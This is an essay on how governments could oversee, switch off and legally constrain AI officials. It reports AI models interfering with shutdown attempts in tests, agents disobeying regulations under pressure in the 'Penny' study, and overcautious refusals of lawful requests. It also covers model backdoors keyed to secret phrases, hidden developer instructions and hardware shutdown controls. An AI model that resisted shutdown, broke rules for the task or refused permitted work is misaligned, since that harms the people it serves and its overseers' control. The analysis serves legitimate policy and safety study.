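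For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's injunction against the broader measures also remains in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

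### Did Anthropic have a switch?

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access Claude after deployment, though the Pentagon's original case had assumed it could. The limits on use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the Pentagon's copies or see how the department used the model, so it might never have learned of a breach. One monitoring tool scored the risk of each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

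The appeals court worried about a different kind of control, in which a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks. That training still works on a computer the developer cannot reach. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised. According to Steptoe, the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

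There seems to be little evidence of actual refusals. Lin's order describes only one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the general concern is reasonable, because an agency can't easily tell in advance what a model will refuse to do and may find out at a bad moment.

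### A company's switch, or no outside switch

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when the vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The objection is stronger for a benefits agency, where claimants would be the first to suffer if the service stopped, than for the Pentagon, which said it had many other vendors. The vendor's managers, whom nobody elected, could threaten to suspend the service during a price negotiation, and a foreign vendor's government could order it to suspend the service.

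A government that nobody outside can stop is dangerous too, because carrying out a court order then depends on officials who may have ordered the violation themselves. Vendors are a weak safeguard because they want to keep their customers and often can't see what the software is doing. Hegseth's remark about other vendors also suggests that an agency can usually find a vendor with fewer objections.

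It is probably better to forbid vendors to suspend an essential service on their own judgment, but require them to shut it off when a court orders them to. A judge can threaten a vendor's assets, and the vendor's engineers don't report to the minister. A US injunction could already cover a company that knowingly keeps running a prohibited system. A court order to the vendor doesn't help if the agency runs the software itself, as the Pentagon in effect did. An outside body would then have to control something else that the software needs.

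### Identity records and public registers

Many organisations that deal with an AI agent don't know whose it is. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. They compare this to aircraft records, which cover individual Boeing 747s as well as the 747 as a type. A bank that received strange payment orders from the benefits agent could look up the identifier and phone the responsible official.

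An identifier can be used to control an AI agent only if others refuse to deal with agents that lack a valid one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the government's own agents could refuse to work with any agent whose ID does not show that it has passed a minimum test of obeying the law. If the bank, the printing contractor and the database all checked IDs, cancelling an agent's ID would have much the same effect as revoking its credentials. The agent could still act wherever nobody checks, for example by posting on a public website.

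Leibo and colleagues suggest giving agents with no identifiable owner a cryptographic address, so that others could identify and reach them without a central register. An ordinary register should be enough for government agents, since the state knows, or ought to know, which agents it runs.

The Netherlands has published a register of government algorithms since December 2022. It helps citizens and journalists find out which algorithms exist, but a program can still run without being registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* would make registration a condition of access to government systems and have the state operate or accredit the register. The operator would owe duties of independence to a court or regulator. Without that independence, a minister could have a prohibited agent registered again under another name.

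### Credentials that expire

A revocation takes effect only when the systems that accept the credential receive it. If the bank loses its connection to the list of revoked credentials at noon, it may go on accepting the agent's payment orders all afternoon. An expiry time limits the damage. If the agent sends an order every ten seconds, the bank could accept another 8,640 orders on a 24-hour credential issued at noon, but at most 90 on a 15-minute one.

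The effect of expiry also depends on who renews the credential. If the agency's own server renews it automatically, expiry only protects against a failed connection. But if an independent inspector had to approve a renewal every three months, the agent would lose its powers unless the inspector was satisfied. The burden of proof would then fall on the agency, as it fell on the government when Congress set conditions for CAPPS II. The inspector would need enough staff to examine each system properly, or the renewals would become a formality.

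Expiry can also cause accidents. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a day. If a benefits agent's credentials lapsed because somebody forgot a form, the harm could be worse. It would be safer to let only some of its powers lapse, so that it kept making existing payments but could no longer cut or refuse any.

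### Chips that run only certified systems

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown controls should be somewhere the agent can't alter them. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched a system that monitors agents from separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports Nvidia's claim that the system can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted environment. This protects an agency from its own agent, but the agency presumably controls the hardware, so the public isn't protected if the agency itself is at fault.

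O'Keefe and colleagues go further and suggest chips that run an AI agent only if a certifying body has approved it as law-following. They compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware lets Apple decide which apps people can install. Congress could require the government to run AI agents only on such chips. If the certifier then withdrew its approval, no copy of the agent's weights would run on government computers with these chips, which no other measure in this section achieves.

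A chip can check which model it is running, but it can't easily judge whether an order is lawful, so a certified model that obeyed an unlawful order would pass. Agencies also own many older chips that can't check the model at all. A certifier that answered to the president could approve whatever the president wanted, while a mistake or a hack at an independent certifier could shut down every agency at once. Nvidia argued in 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Such checks may suit a few dangerous uses, such as police or military agents, better than government as a whole.

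### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The aim was to stop the company from profiting from data it should not have used.

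The FTC probably could not order a public body to do the same. Its powers cover "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the D.C. Circuit held in 1990 that a state acting in its sovereign capacity is not a "person" for this purpose. Those powers don't seem to cover federal agencies either. But the FTC could act against a vendor, and an agency that relied on the vendor's computers would then lose the model even if the agency had done nothing wrong.

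European data protection authorities are better able to switch off an AI official, because their powers cover public bodies. In December 2024 the board that coordinates them advised that an authority could order the deletion of a model that its developer had trained on unlawfully processed data. The advice doesn't help much against a lawfully trained model that an agency uses to break the law.

Nobody can prove that every copy of the weights has been deleted, so a deletion order relies on the honesty of whoever swears that it was carried out. Deletion can also destroy evidence. If an AI official stopped someone's benefits, that person may need the same version of the model to show how it handled their case. A court could instead order the agency to give the weights to an independent custodian and delete its own copies. The court could allow the custodian to run the model only to investigate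 what it had done.

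## What happens to the decisions it has already made?

Deleting an AI official does not cancel its decisions. If it refused somebody's disability benefit last month, the refusal stays in force until the agency withdraws it or a court cancels it. Likewise, if a human planning officer goes to prison for taking bribes, the permits he signed usually remain valid until the planning authority or a court cancels them.

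This is useful because people build houses and take out loans based on official decisions. But someone then has to find the unlawful decisions, and software can make many of them before anyone stops it.

### How courts cancel an unlawful decision

The main rule in US federal law, section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 706), requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. Setting a decision aside removes its legal effect, and the agency normally has to decide the case again. An injunction against using the AI system only prevents new decisions.

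The Act defines agency action to include orders, licences, sanctions and refusals, and the definition doesn't depend on who or what produced them. A refusal by software is therefore probably agency action. It may be easier to challenge than a person's, because courts judge a decision by the agency's reasons at the time and ignore reasons its lawyers think of later. If nobody can say why the software refused an application, a court could find the refusal arbitrary.

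Courts sometimes leave an unlawful decision in force while the agency corrects it, after weighing how serious the error is against how disruptive it would be to cancel the decision. For a system that pays a million pensions, this may be the only sensible order, though some people will keep receiving too little in the meantime.

### When the official had no right to the office

A decision can also be challenged because the person who made it held office unlawfully. Under the de facto officer doctrine, if an official acted under an apparently valid title, the later discovery of a defect in the appointment does not automatically undo the official's acts. For example, couples stay married even if the registrar's appointment turns out to be flawed.

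The doctrine has limits. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds to support a railway, but the law creating their office was invalid. The US Supreme Court held the bonds void, because nobody can be a de facto officer if the office itself does not exist.

*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) limited the doctrine further. An in-house judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had ruled that Raymond Lucia misled clients about a retirement strategy. The commission's staff had appointed the judge, but the Constitution required the commissioners to do so. Lucia had objected in time, so the Supreme Court gave him a new hearing. It also required a different judge, because the original one could not be expected to consider the case as if he had not already decided it.

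In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the prosecutions of James Comey, a former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. She found that US Attorney General Pam Bondi had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, as an interim US attorney. Halligan alone had presented both cases to grand juries. The judge rejected Bondi's attempt to approve Halligan's work retroactively, and the government appealed. Two months earlier, a judge in Nevada had barred another unlawfully serving US attorney from supervising several prosecutions but let the charges stand, mainly because properly authorised prosecutors had brought them.

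The de facto officer doctrine fits an AI official badly, because the AI generally has no office to hold, even defectively. A court would more likely ask whether the agency had the power to let software decide, and whether an authorised human had really adopted the result. On that approach, Samruk-Kazyna's board decisions would probably remain valid even if SKAI's seat is unlawful, because the human members apparently voted the same way.

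*Lucia* also suggests that someone entitled to a fresh decision should not get it from another instance running on the same weights, since that would be much like sending Lucia back to the same judge.

### The tax letter that was not a decision

A court can set aside a decision only if one was made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter counted as a decision.

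Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. A tax officer, Ian Celantano, later typed a few details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and called this a "payout figure" that included interest.

Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. The template didn't let him change the wording or the interest calculation, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, which lent him the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error. In 2016 it waived only a very small part of the interest.

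Moshinsky and Derrington, who formed the majority, agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The tax office had therefore made no decision in 2014 and was free to make one later. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to arise very often.

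Kerr dissented, and doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work. He thought the law had to recognise that decisions can now be made without human mental input. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed the typist's mistaken version without checking it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and Kerr thought the same applied here. He also pointed out that the letter might have led the bank to lend money it would otherwise have refused.

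The judges unanimously refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter was a contract or a promise the tax office had to keep, because he raised these points too late. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

The majority reasonably worried that the treasury could be bound by a software fault that sent everyone a tax waiver, but their test works badly for an AI official that handles cases alone. Under that test, such an official would never make a decision unless a court found that software has mental processes. Anyone it granted a licence would have no decision to rely on. Because Australia's main statute on judicial review mostly covers "decisions", anyone it refused might also have nothing to challenge, though they could ask a court to order the agency to decide. The test may therefore be hardest on people who received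 a favourable letter and acted on it.

Australia has largely dealt with this problem one statute at a time. Its social security and migration laws, for example, have treated the output of an authorised computer program as an official's decision since before Pintarich's case. After the Robodebt Royal Commission called for broader reform, the government consulted in late 2024 on general rules for automated decisions. An amendment to the Privacy Act also requires organisations, from December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make using personal data. People can then learn that software is deciding, but not whether they can rely on the result. Germany has dealt with the problem more directly in its general law on administrative procedure, which since 2017 has allowed fully automated decisions where a statute permits them and leaves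 the agency no discretion.

### The humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT's help

An American case raised a different question, which was whose decision it was. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled on the cancellation of more than 1,400 research grants worth over $100 million that the endowment had awarded. The cancellation letters went out in April 2025 under the name of the endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald.

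Two employees of DOGE, a White House unit set up to cut government spending, had chosen the grants. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated its grants for links to DEI. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants in which the staff had found no link. For each, he asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation.

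Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses. Fox put these answers into the lists of grants to cancel.

McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare grants that clearly had nothing to do with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

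McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decision, although the government argued that McDonald had. McDonald could not overrule DOGE or explain why some grants had survived, and she called his signature a "fig leaf". The government could not blame the software either. SDNY Blog quotes her describing ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument". She ruled that the decision had no legal effect because Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. She also found that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection.

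DOGE would have lacked this power even if Fox had read every grant application himself. The ruling is still useful to people harmed by an AI official, because the court treated the software's output as the act of whoever used it and did not accept a signature as proof that the signatory had made the decision. It doesn't settle the question in *Pintarich*, though, because Fox certainly meant to cancel the grants.

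McMahon permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government also had to rescind its cancellation letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately. Anyone seeking a court order for payment may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, said her grant required her to take leave from teaching. Her grant period had ended four months before the ruling.

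### Should courts cancel whatever an AI henchman decides?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that courts should set aside as unlawful any directive they can trace to an AI henchman.

Courts can already set aside an unlawful directive, so the proposal matters most when a directive looks lawful or nobody can prove that it isn't. A politically motivated tax audit, for example, may look legal. Under the proposal, the person audited could have it set aside just by showing that a henchman had chosen them. Officials would also have a reason to avoid using henchmen, because a court could cancel the henchmen's work at any time. American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence for similar reasons, even when the evidence is true.

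It would often be hard to prove that an AI henchman was involved. In the grants case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more, including the first evidence that ChatGPT had been used. The claimants' lawyers could also question Fox under oath. Someone challenging a single benefit decision would rarely have the money for this, and courts normally review such decisions on the agency's own file.

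The claimant would also have to prove that the agent was a henchman, meaning that it tended to obey unlawful orders. If the agency had kept the same version, experts could test this by giving it such orders. It would be simpler to require agencies to record which AI system contributed to each decision and whether it had passed an approved test of obeying the law. If the record was missing, the court could presume that the system had failed the test.

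The word "traceable" needs a limit too. A directive should not be invalid just because a henchman corrected its spelling. A sensible test would be whether the henchman could have affected the outcome, for instance by choosing whom to investigate or supplying the facts.

The proposal is harder to defend when people have relied on the decision. A strict version could cancel the residence permit of somebody who did nothing wrong and didn't know software was involved. The de facto officer doctrine suggests a compromise in which people keep what they received in good faith, but the government cannot enforce penalties or debts that an AI henchman imposed. Similarly, under German law an agency can generally withdraw an unlawful fine, but not an unlawful benefit payment that the recipient reasonably trusted and has already spent.

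This compromise doesn't settle every case, because one decision can help one person and harm another. If a henchman approved a factory next to somebody's home, the court would still have to choose between the owner who built it and the neighbour.

### Finding 2,000 unlawful decisions among 100,000

Suppose an AI official has made 100,000 decisions, and 2% are unlawful, but nobody knows which. If a human needs five hours to review each case, reviewing all of them takes 500,000 hours, or 250 hours for each unlawful decision found. At 1,800 working hours a year, the full review takes about 280 staff-years.

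Cancelling all 100,000 decisions would be quick, but if they granted people something, it would harm the 98,000 people whose decisions were lawful. It might not save any work, because the agency would have to decide the cases again. Cancelling demands for money would be much easier to justify, because the state would bear the cost.

An agency could instead review a random sample. In 2,000 cases it would expect to find about 40 unlawful decisions. The estimated error rate would probably be within 0.6 percentage points of the true rate, but about 1,960 people would be left without a remedy. A sample is more useful if it reveals a pattern. Suppose 36 of the 40 errors concern people with two jobs, who account for 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions. Reviewing the rest of that group should bring the total found to about 1,800.

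The agency could also reopen cases on request. Many people would probably not ask, since fewer than a third of Robodebt's victims registered for the 2026 settlement. If 30% of the people with unlawful decisions asked for a review, the agency would correct 600 cases. If 5% of the people with lawful decisions also asked, it would have a total of 5,500 cases to review. The people who didn't ask might well include those least able to deal with officials.

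The agency could also have new software decide all the cases again. If it caught 95% of the unlawful decisions but wrongly flagged 3% of the lawful ones, it would flag 1,900 unlawful decisions and 2,940 lawful ones for humans to check.

| Method | Hours of human review | Staff-years | Unlawful decisions found | Unlawful decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 500,000 | 280 | 2,000 | 0 |
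| Random sample of 2,000 | 10,000 | 6 | 40 | 1,960 |
| Sample, then review the group with most errors | 34,500 | 19 | 1,804 | 196 |
| Reopen on request | 27,500 | 15 | 600 | 1,400 |
| New software, with humans checking what it flags | 24,200 | 13 | 1,900 | 100 |

These figures assume that human reviewers make no mistakes. The new software looks best only because of the accuracy assumed for it. If it ran on the same weights as the old system, it might miss most of the same errors. Human review of its answers also matters a great deal, because if they took effect automatically, the software would wrongly change 2,940 lawful decisions, more than the number of unlawful ones it was supposed to fix.

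The agency should therefore also review a random sample of the decisions that the new software did not flag. On these assumptions, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one unlawful decision. If reviewers found ten, roughly 950 unlawful decisions would remain among all the unflagged cases, and the agency would need a better method of finding them.

The best approach is probably to combine these methods. During the review, the agency should keep paying benefits and stop collecting debts that rest on the software's decisions. It should write to all 100,000 people and reopen any case on request, because people know their own circumstances and may spot an error that both systems missed.

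## Could governments be limited to AI that is built to obey the law?

Searching 100,000 decisions for the unlawful ones is slow and expensive, and some of the harm will be permanent. It would be better if the software refused to make unlawful decisions in the first place. In their 2025 article on law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that governments should have to use AI agents built to refuse to break the law, at least where the agents hold serious power over people.

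### What the proposal requires

The law would first have to make AI agents "legal actors", with duties of their own. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think this makes sense because AI agents, unlike cows or rocks, can read a statute and change their plans. Nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

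For offences that require intent or knowledge, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several solutions, such as presuming that an agent knows whatever somebody typed into it, or writing versions of offences for AI that leave out the mental element. The software's state of mind matters less if the aim is prevention, because an agent that never makes a false statement to get money doesn't commit that kind of fraud.

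Developers would have to train agents to refuse illegal orders. Legal scholars used to assume that a programmer would need to translate each rule into code, which is feasible for a speed limit but hopeless for "cruel and unusual punishment". Language models can work from the text of the law, so O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be generally disposed to obey it. They care most about obedience to the constitution, the core of criminal law and the basic rules against injuring people. They don't insist that agents obey every law, and they might let an agent take some legal risks.

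Finally, an agency would have to prove that an AI agent follows the law before putting it to work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding and specify the test. They consider this proof essential for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, but accept that an agent designing leaflets for national parks may not need it.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's rule-follower

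Penalties work poorly on software and often on the state, and an AI official is both software and part of the state. A company can at least lose money when its AI agent breaks the law, which is partly why O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan don't ask for the same requirement in the private sector.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare an AI henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit because a police stop would be far worse for him than arriving late. Other motorists would think he was a model driver. But if he knew there were no police on the road, he would have no reason to slow down.

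The smuggler resembles Holmes's "bad man", who obeys only to avoid penalties. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought this picture left out the way many people treat rules. Someone who takes what Hart called the "internal point of view" uses a rule to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's, whether or not they think the rule is morally good. A chess player, for example, moves a bishop diagonally because the rules require it, not for fear of a penalty.

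Philosophers dispute whether software can have a point of view, but O'Keefe and colleagues only need it to act like someone who accepts the law in Hart's sense. If an unlawful act would bring a large gain and nobody could detect it, the henchman commits the act, while the law-following agent refuses.

The law already keeps some lawbreakers out of government jobs. People with felony convictions generally can't join the FBI or the armed forces and usually can't get a security clearance, though no rule bars them from all federal work. O'Keefe and colleagues would disqualify AI henchmen on the same principle.

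The analogy with human applicants isn't exact, because they are eligible until a court convicts them, whereas an AI agent would have to pass a test first. That is closer to how governments treat new medicines. Requiring the test still seems fair, since an agent has no career to lose and every copy of it would share any fault.

### Forty names from the White House

Suppose the US tax authority, the IRS, uses an AI agent to select returns for audit. A White House aide sends the agent 40 names and tells it to open audits by Friday.

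The agent first checks the aide's login, which shows that he works for the president. It then searches for the relevant law and finds 26 U.S.C. 7217, a 1998 statute that makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask IRS officials to audit a particular taxpayer. The agent compares the order with the statute and finds that the aide is on the president's staff, the list names particular taxpayers, and none of the narrow exceptions applies. An order to audit more large partnerships would have been different, because it would not have named particular taxpayers.

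The agent refuses and tells the aide why. A law-following agent only has to decline to take part, so it doesn't lock his account or try to get him dismissed. It records the order, the sender, the time, the statute and its reasons for refusing in a log that neither the aide nor the agency's managers can alter. IRS employees must report such requests to an inspector general at the Treasury, so the agent sends a report there too.

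The same order would be harder to catch if it came through an IRS manager who didn't mention the White House. The agent would see an ordinary instruction from someone entitled to give it. The agent could check whether the 40 returns resemble the ones it normally selects, and consult a human lawyer if they don't. But the manager could hide the 40 names in a list of 4,000. An agent can only judge an order by the facts it has, and people who give unlawful orders have good reason to withhold relevant facts.

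In this example, both the ban and the duty to report refer to an "officer or employee" of the IRS. Under a literal reading, the aide commits no crime by asking software for the audits, and the software has nothing to report. A court might treat his message as an indirect request to the humans who run the system, but it would be safer for Congress to amend the statute.

### Who decides when the law is unclear?

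Many orders will be harder to judge than this one. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult human lawyers in hard cases, though doing so for every legal question would make them very inefficient. The choice of lawyers then matters. In the executive branch, the obvious choice is the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that writes legal opinions for the government. That office wrote the 2002 opinion that allowed the CIA to waterboard prisoners. In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform so that biased opinions can't be used to approve harmful uses of AI.

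The agent could instead predict how a court would rule and act on the prediction. Lawyers often do this for their clients, and an agent could do it in seconds. Holmes defined the law as prophecies of what the courts will do, but he was describing what a bad man wants to know. An official who wants to know only that is a weak safeguard.

One problem is that officials often win in court for reasons unrelated to whether they acted lawfully. The Albanian deputies who challenged Diella lost because the court had no power to hear their complaint, and the Michigan officials who ran MiDAS had qualified immunity. An agent that predicted these results correctly might conclude that the conduct was acceptable. Worse, it might treat any order that nobody can challenge as lawful.

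A better question would be how a court would rule on whether the act was lawful. The answer would still be a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the agent may act. Suppose an agent has 10,000 orders that all depend on the same unsettled point of law, and it estimates a 60% chance that they are lawful. If it carries out every order that is probably lawful, there is a 40% chance that it will break the law 10,000 times. A human official might take the same risk, but would probably handle only a few cases before somebody sued.

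The required probability that an order is lawful should therefore depend on how much harm the order could do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent might delay a tax refund on a 60% chance that this is lawful, but it should not deport somebody on those odds. For serious acts, it would be safest to wait for written approval from a human lawyer who doesn't report to the person giving the order. If a court later finds the act unlawful, that lawyer can be asked to explain the advice.

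### What happens when AI agents meet a legal rule

Several research groups have measured whether today's agents obey rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve language models played "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat. An employee needed toner cartridges. The cheapest of five suppliers charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week.

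Penny's instructions mentioned a state regulation on such purchases. The researchers varied how firmly they worded the regulation and what they wrote about fines, and ran each version 25 times per model. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | "Requires", no fine mentioned | "Requires", small fine, audit unlikely | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
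| Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash (Z.ai) | 83% | 62% | 19% |

When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed. The small fine was $2,400, equal to the extra cost of the cheapest certified supplier. Since an audit was unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Some models behaved like Holmes's bad man, but only when they were told about the fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine.

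Across all combinations of wording and fines, the models chose a certified supplier in 43.5% to 89.5% of runs. These totals make the models look less law-abiding than they were, because in a third of the combinations Penny was told that the rule wasn't mandatory.

The results were more worrying when the employee said the purchase was urgent. With neutral wording and a small fine, no model then obeyed the law in more than 9% of runs. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws "regardless of user request" brought Qwen back to 100%, but GPT-OSS only to 45%, and three models stayed at zero. So writing "obey the law" in an agent's instructions isn't enough. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey, which is a good argument for testing each model directly.

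In 96% of 6,743 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so someone reading it could have noticed the problem. When an employee asked Penny to double-check an unlawful choice, many of the models corrected it.

Other tests also suggest that agents prioritize the task. *ScrapeBench* (2026) measured whether agents collecting data obey websites' bans on automated copying, which appear in the terms of service or in a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid. With neutral prompts, the agents complied less than 5% of the time. Ignoring such a ban isn't always illegal, so low compliance doesn't necessarily mean the agents broke the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents similarly tend to put performance before legal constraints. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law when given harmless requests,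 but it doesn't cover tasks with several steps, which make up most of an official's work.

Penny's job is similar to the one Rama promised for Diella. But Penny worked for a company, only recommended a supplier, and was given the regulation. An AI official would often have to find the law itself, and could do much more damage than Penny could. Most of the twelve were open models, which a company can run and adapt itself, and nobody had trained them specifically as law-following AI.

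In the part of the experiment most like an improper order from above, the board set a company policy of putting cost first. Under that policy, five of the models obeyed the regulation in at most 4% of runs. Testing how agents respond to orders like the White House list would be more informative.

### Obeying court orders automatically

In the 2026 agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask how government AI could help courts and legislatures keep control of the executive. They present these ideas as research questions, so many details are still missing.

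Government AI might be able to comply with court orders automatically. For example, an agent that cancels visas could check an electronic register of court orders before each cancellation and stop if an order covered that person. Officials who disliked the order would then have no opportunity to delay compliance.

The drawback is that a single judge could, within minutes, change what every agent in the government does. Judges can already bind whole departments, and *Trump v. CASA* limits how many people an injunction can protect. But departments usually need time to comply, and an appeals court can use that time to suspend a bad order. Automatic compliance would remove this delay, and a forged order could do a lot of damage before anybody noticed.

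It would probably be best to treat orders differently depending on whether their effects can be undone. An order not to deport somebody could take effect immediately, because the government can still deport the person later if it wins on appeal. An order to release confidential files should wait for a human to check it, because nobody can make the files secret again. Courts would also have to sign their orders digitally. Many orders would still need interpretation. If a judge bans benefit cuts "without meaningful human review", someone has to decide what counts as meaningful.

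### Reporting to Congress

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress, send committees updates in real time or answer subpoenas by itself. Such reporting could replace some of the whistleblowing that disappears when software takes over from human staff. In the tax example, the agent could send its record of the 40 names to a congressional committee as well as to the inspector general.

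A system that reported every doubtful order would overwhelm the committee's staff with false alarms. A committee run by the president's party might ignore the real ones, and one run by the opposition might leak them. Officials would learn to phone a human with their worst orders instead, though that person could at least refuse. For secret work, O'Keefe and colleagues raise the possibility of a separate AI auditor that checks the system without revealing sensitive information.

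### Hidden instructions

Somebody could also give the AI a hidden way around the law. A "backdoor" is a hidden feature that makes a model ignore its usual constraints when, for example, a user enters a secret phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one. If the phrase is six words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possibilities.

Inspectors would therefore need to examine how the vendor trained the model and who could change it. They would also have to check that the model in use is the one they tested, which is fairly easy because any change to the weights changes their digital fingerprint.

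Hidden instructions can also be outside the model. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company deploying an agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's. It concludes that agents should be loyal to their principals except when loyalty would violate the law. These instructions are easier to find than a backdoor because they are written in ordinary language, and an agency could be required to keep a copy of every version for inspectors.

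### The president's authority to interpret the law

An AI agent that refuses a president's order as illegal applies a different interpretation of the law from the president's. A February 2025 executive order makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on executive branch employees. If the Constitution gives the president this authority, Congress may be unable to require AI that overrides the president's interpretations. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this objection, but want them to be "airtight" because the Supreme Court has been sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

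One possible reply is that Congress decides what the government may buy, and a president whose AI agent refuses an order can still give it to a human. Soldiers already have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. But this reply weakens as agents replace staff, because an agent's refusal works as a veto if no human is left who could carry out the order.

The conflict would be smaller if agents refused only orders that are clearly unlawful, for example because a court has already ruled on the point. Such a rule would let through some new kinds of abuse but would be easier to defend in court. Rozenshtein raises a more practical difficulty: a president can veto limits on presidential power, or interpret them narrowly once they are law.

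### Too many refusals

A cautious agent may refuse lawful orders too. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI tests in which GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable requests. The tests were about disallowed content, not official orders, and newer models may do better.

When most orders are lawful, even a small error rate can produce more mistaken refusals than justified ones. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful, and it refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. It would make 95 justified refusals and 1,998 mistaken ones. If officials found that about 19 out of 20 refusals were wrong, they would soon demand an override button, and they would use it on the justified refusals as well.

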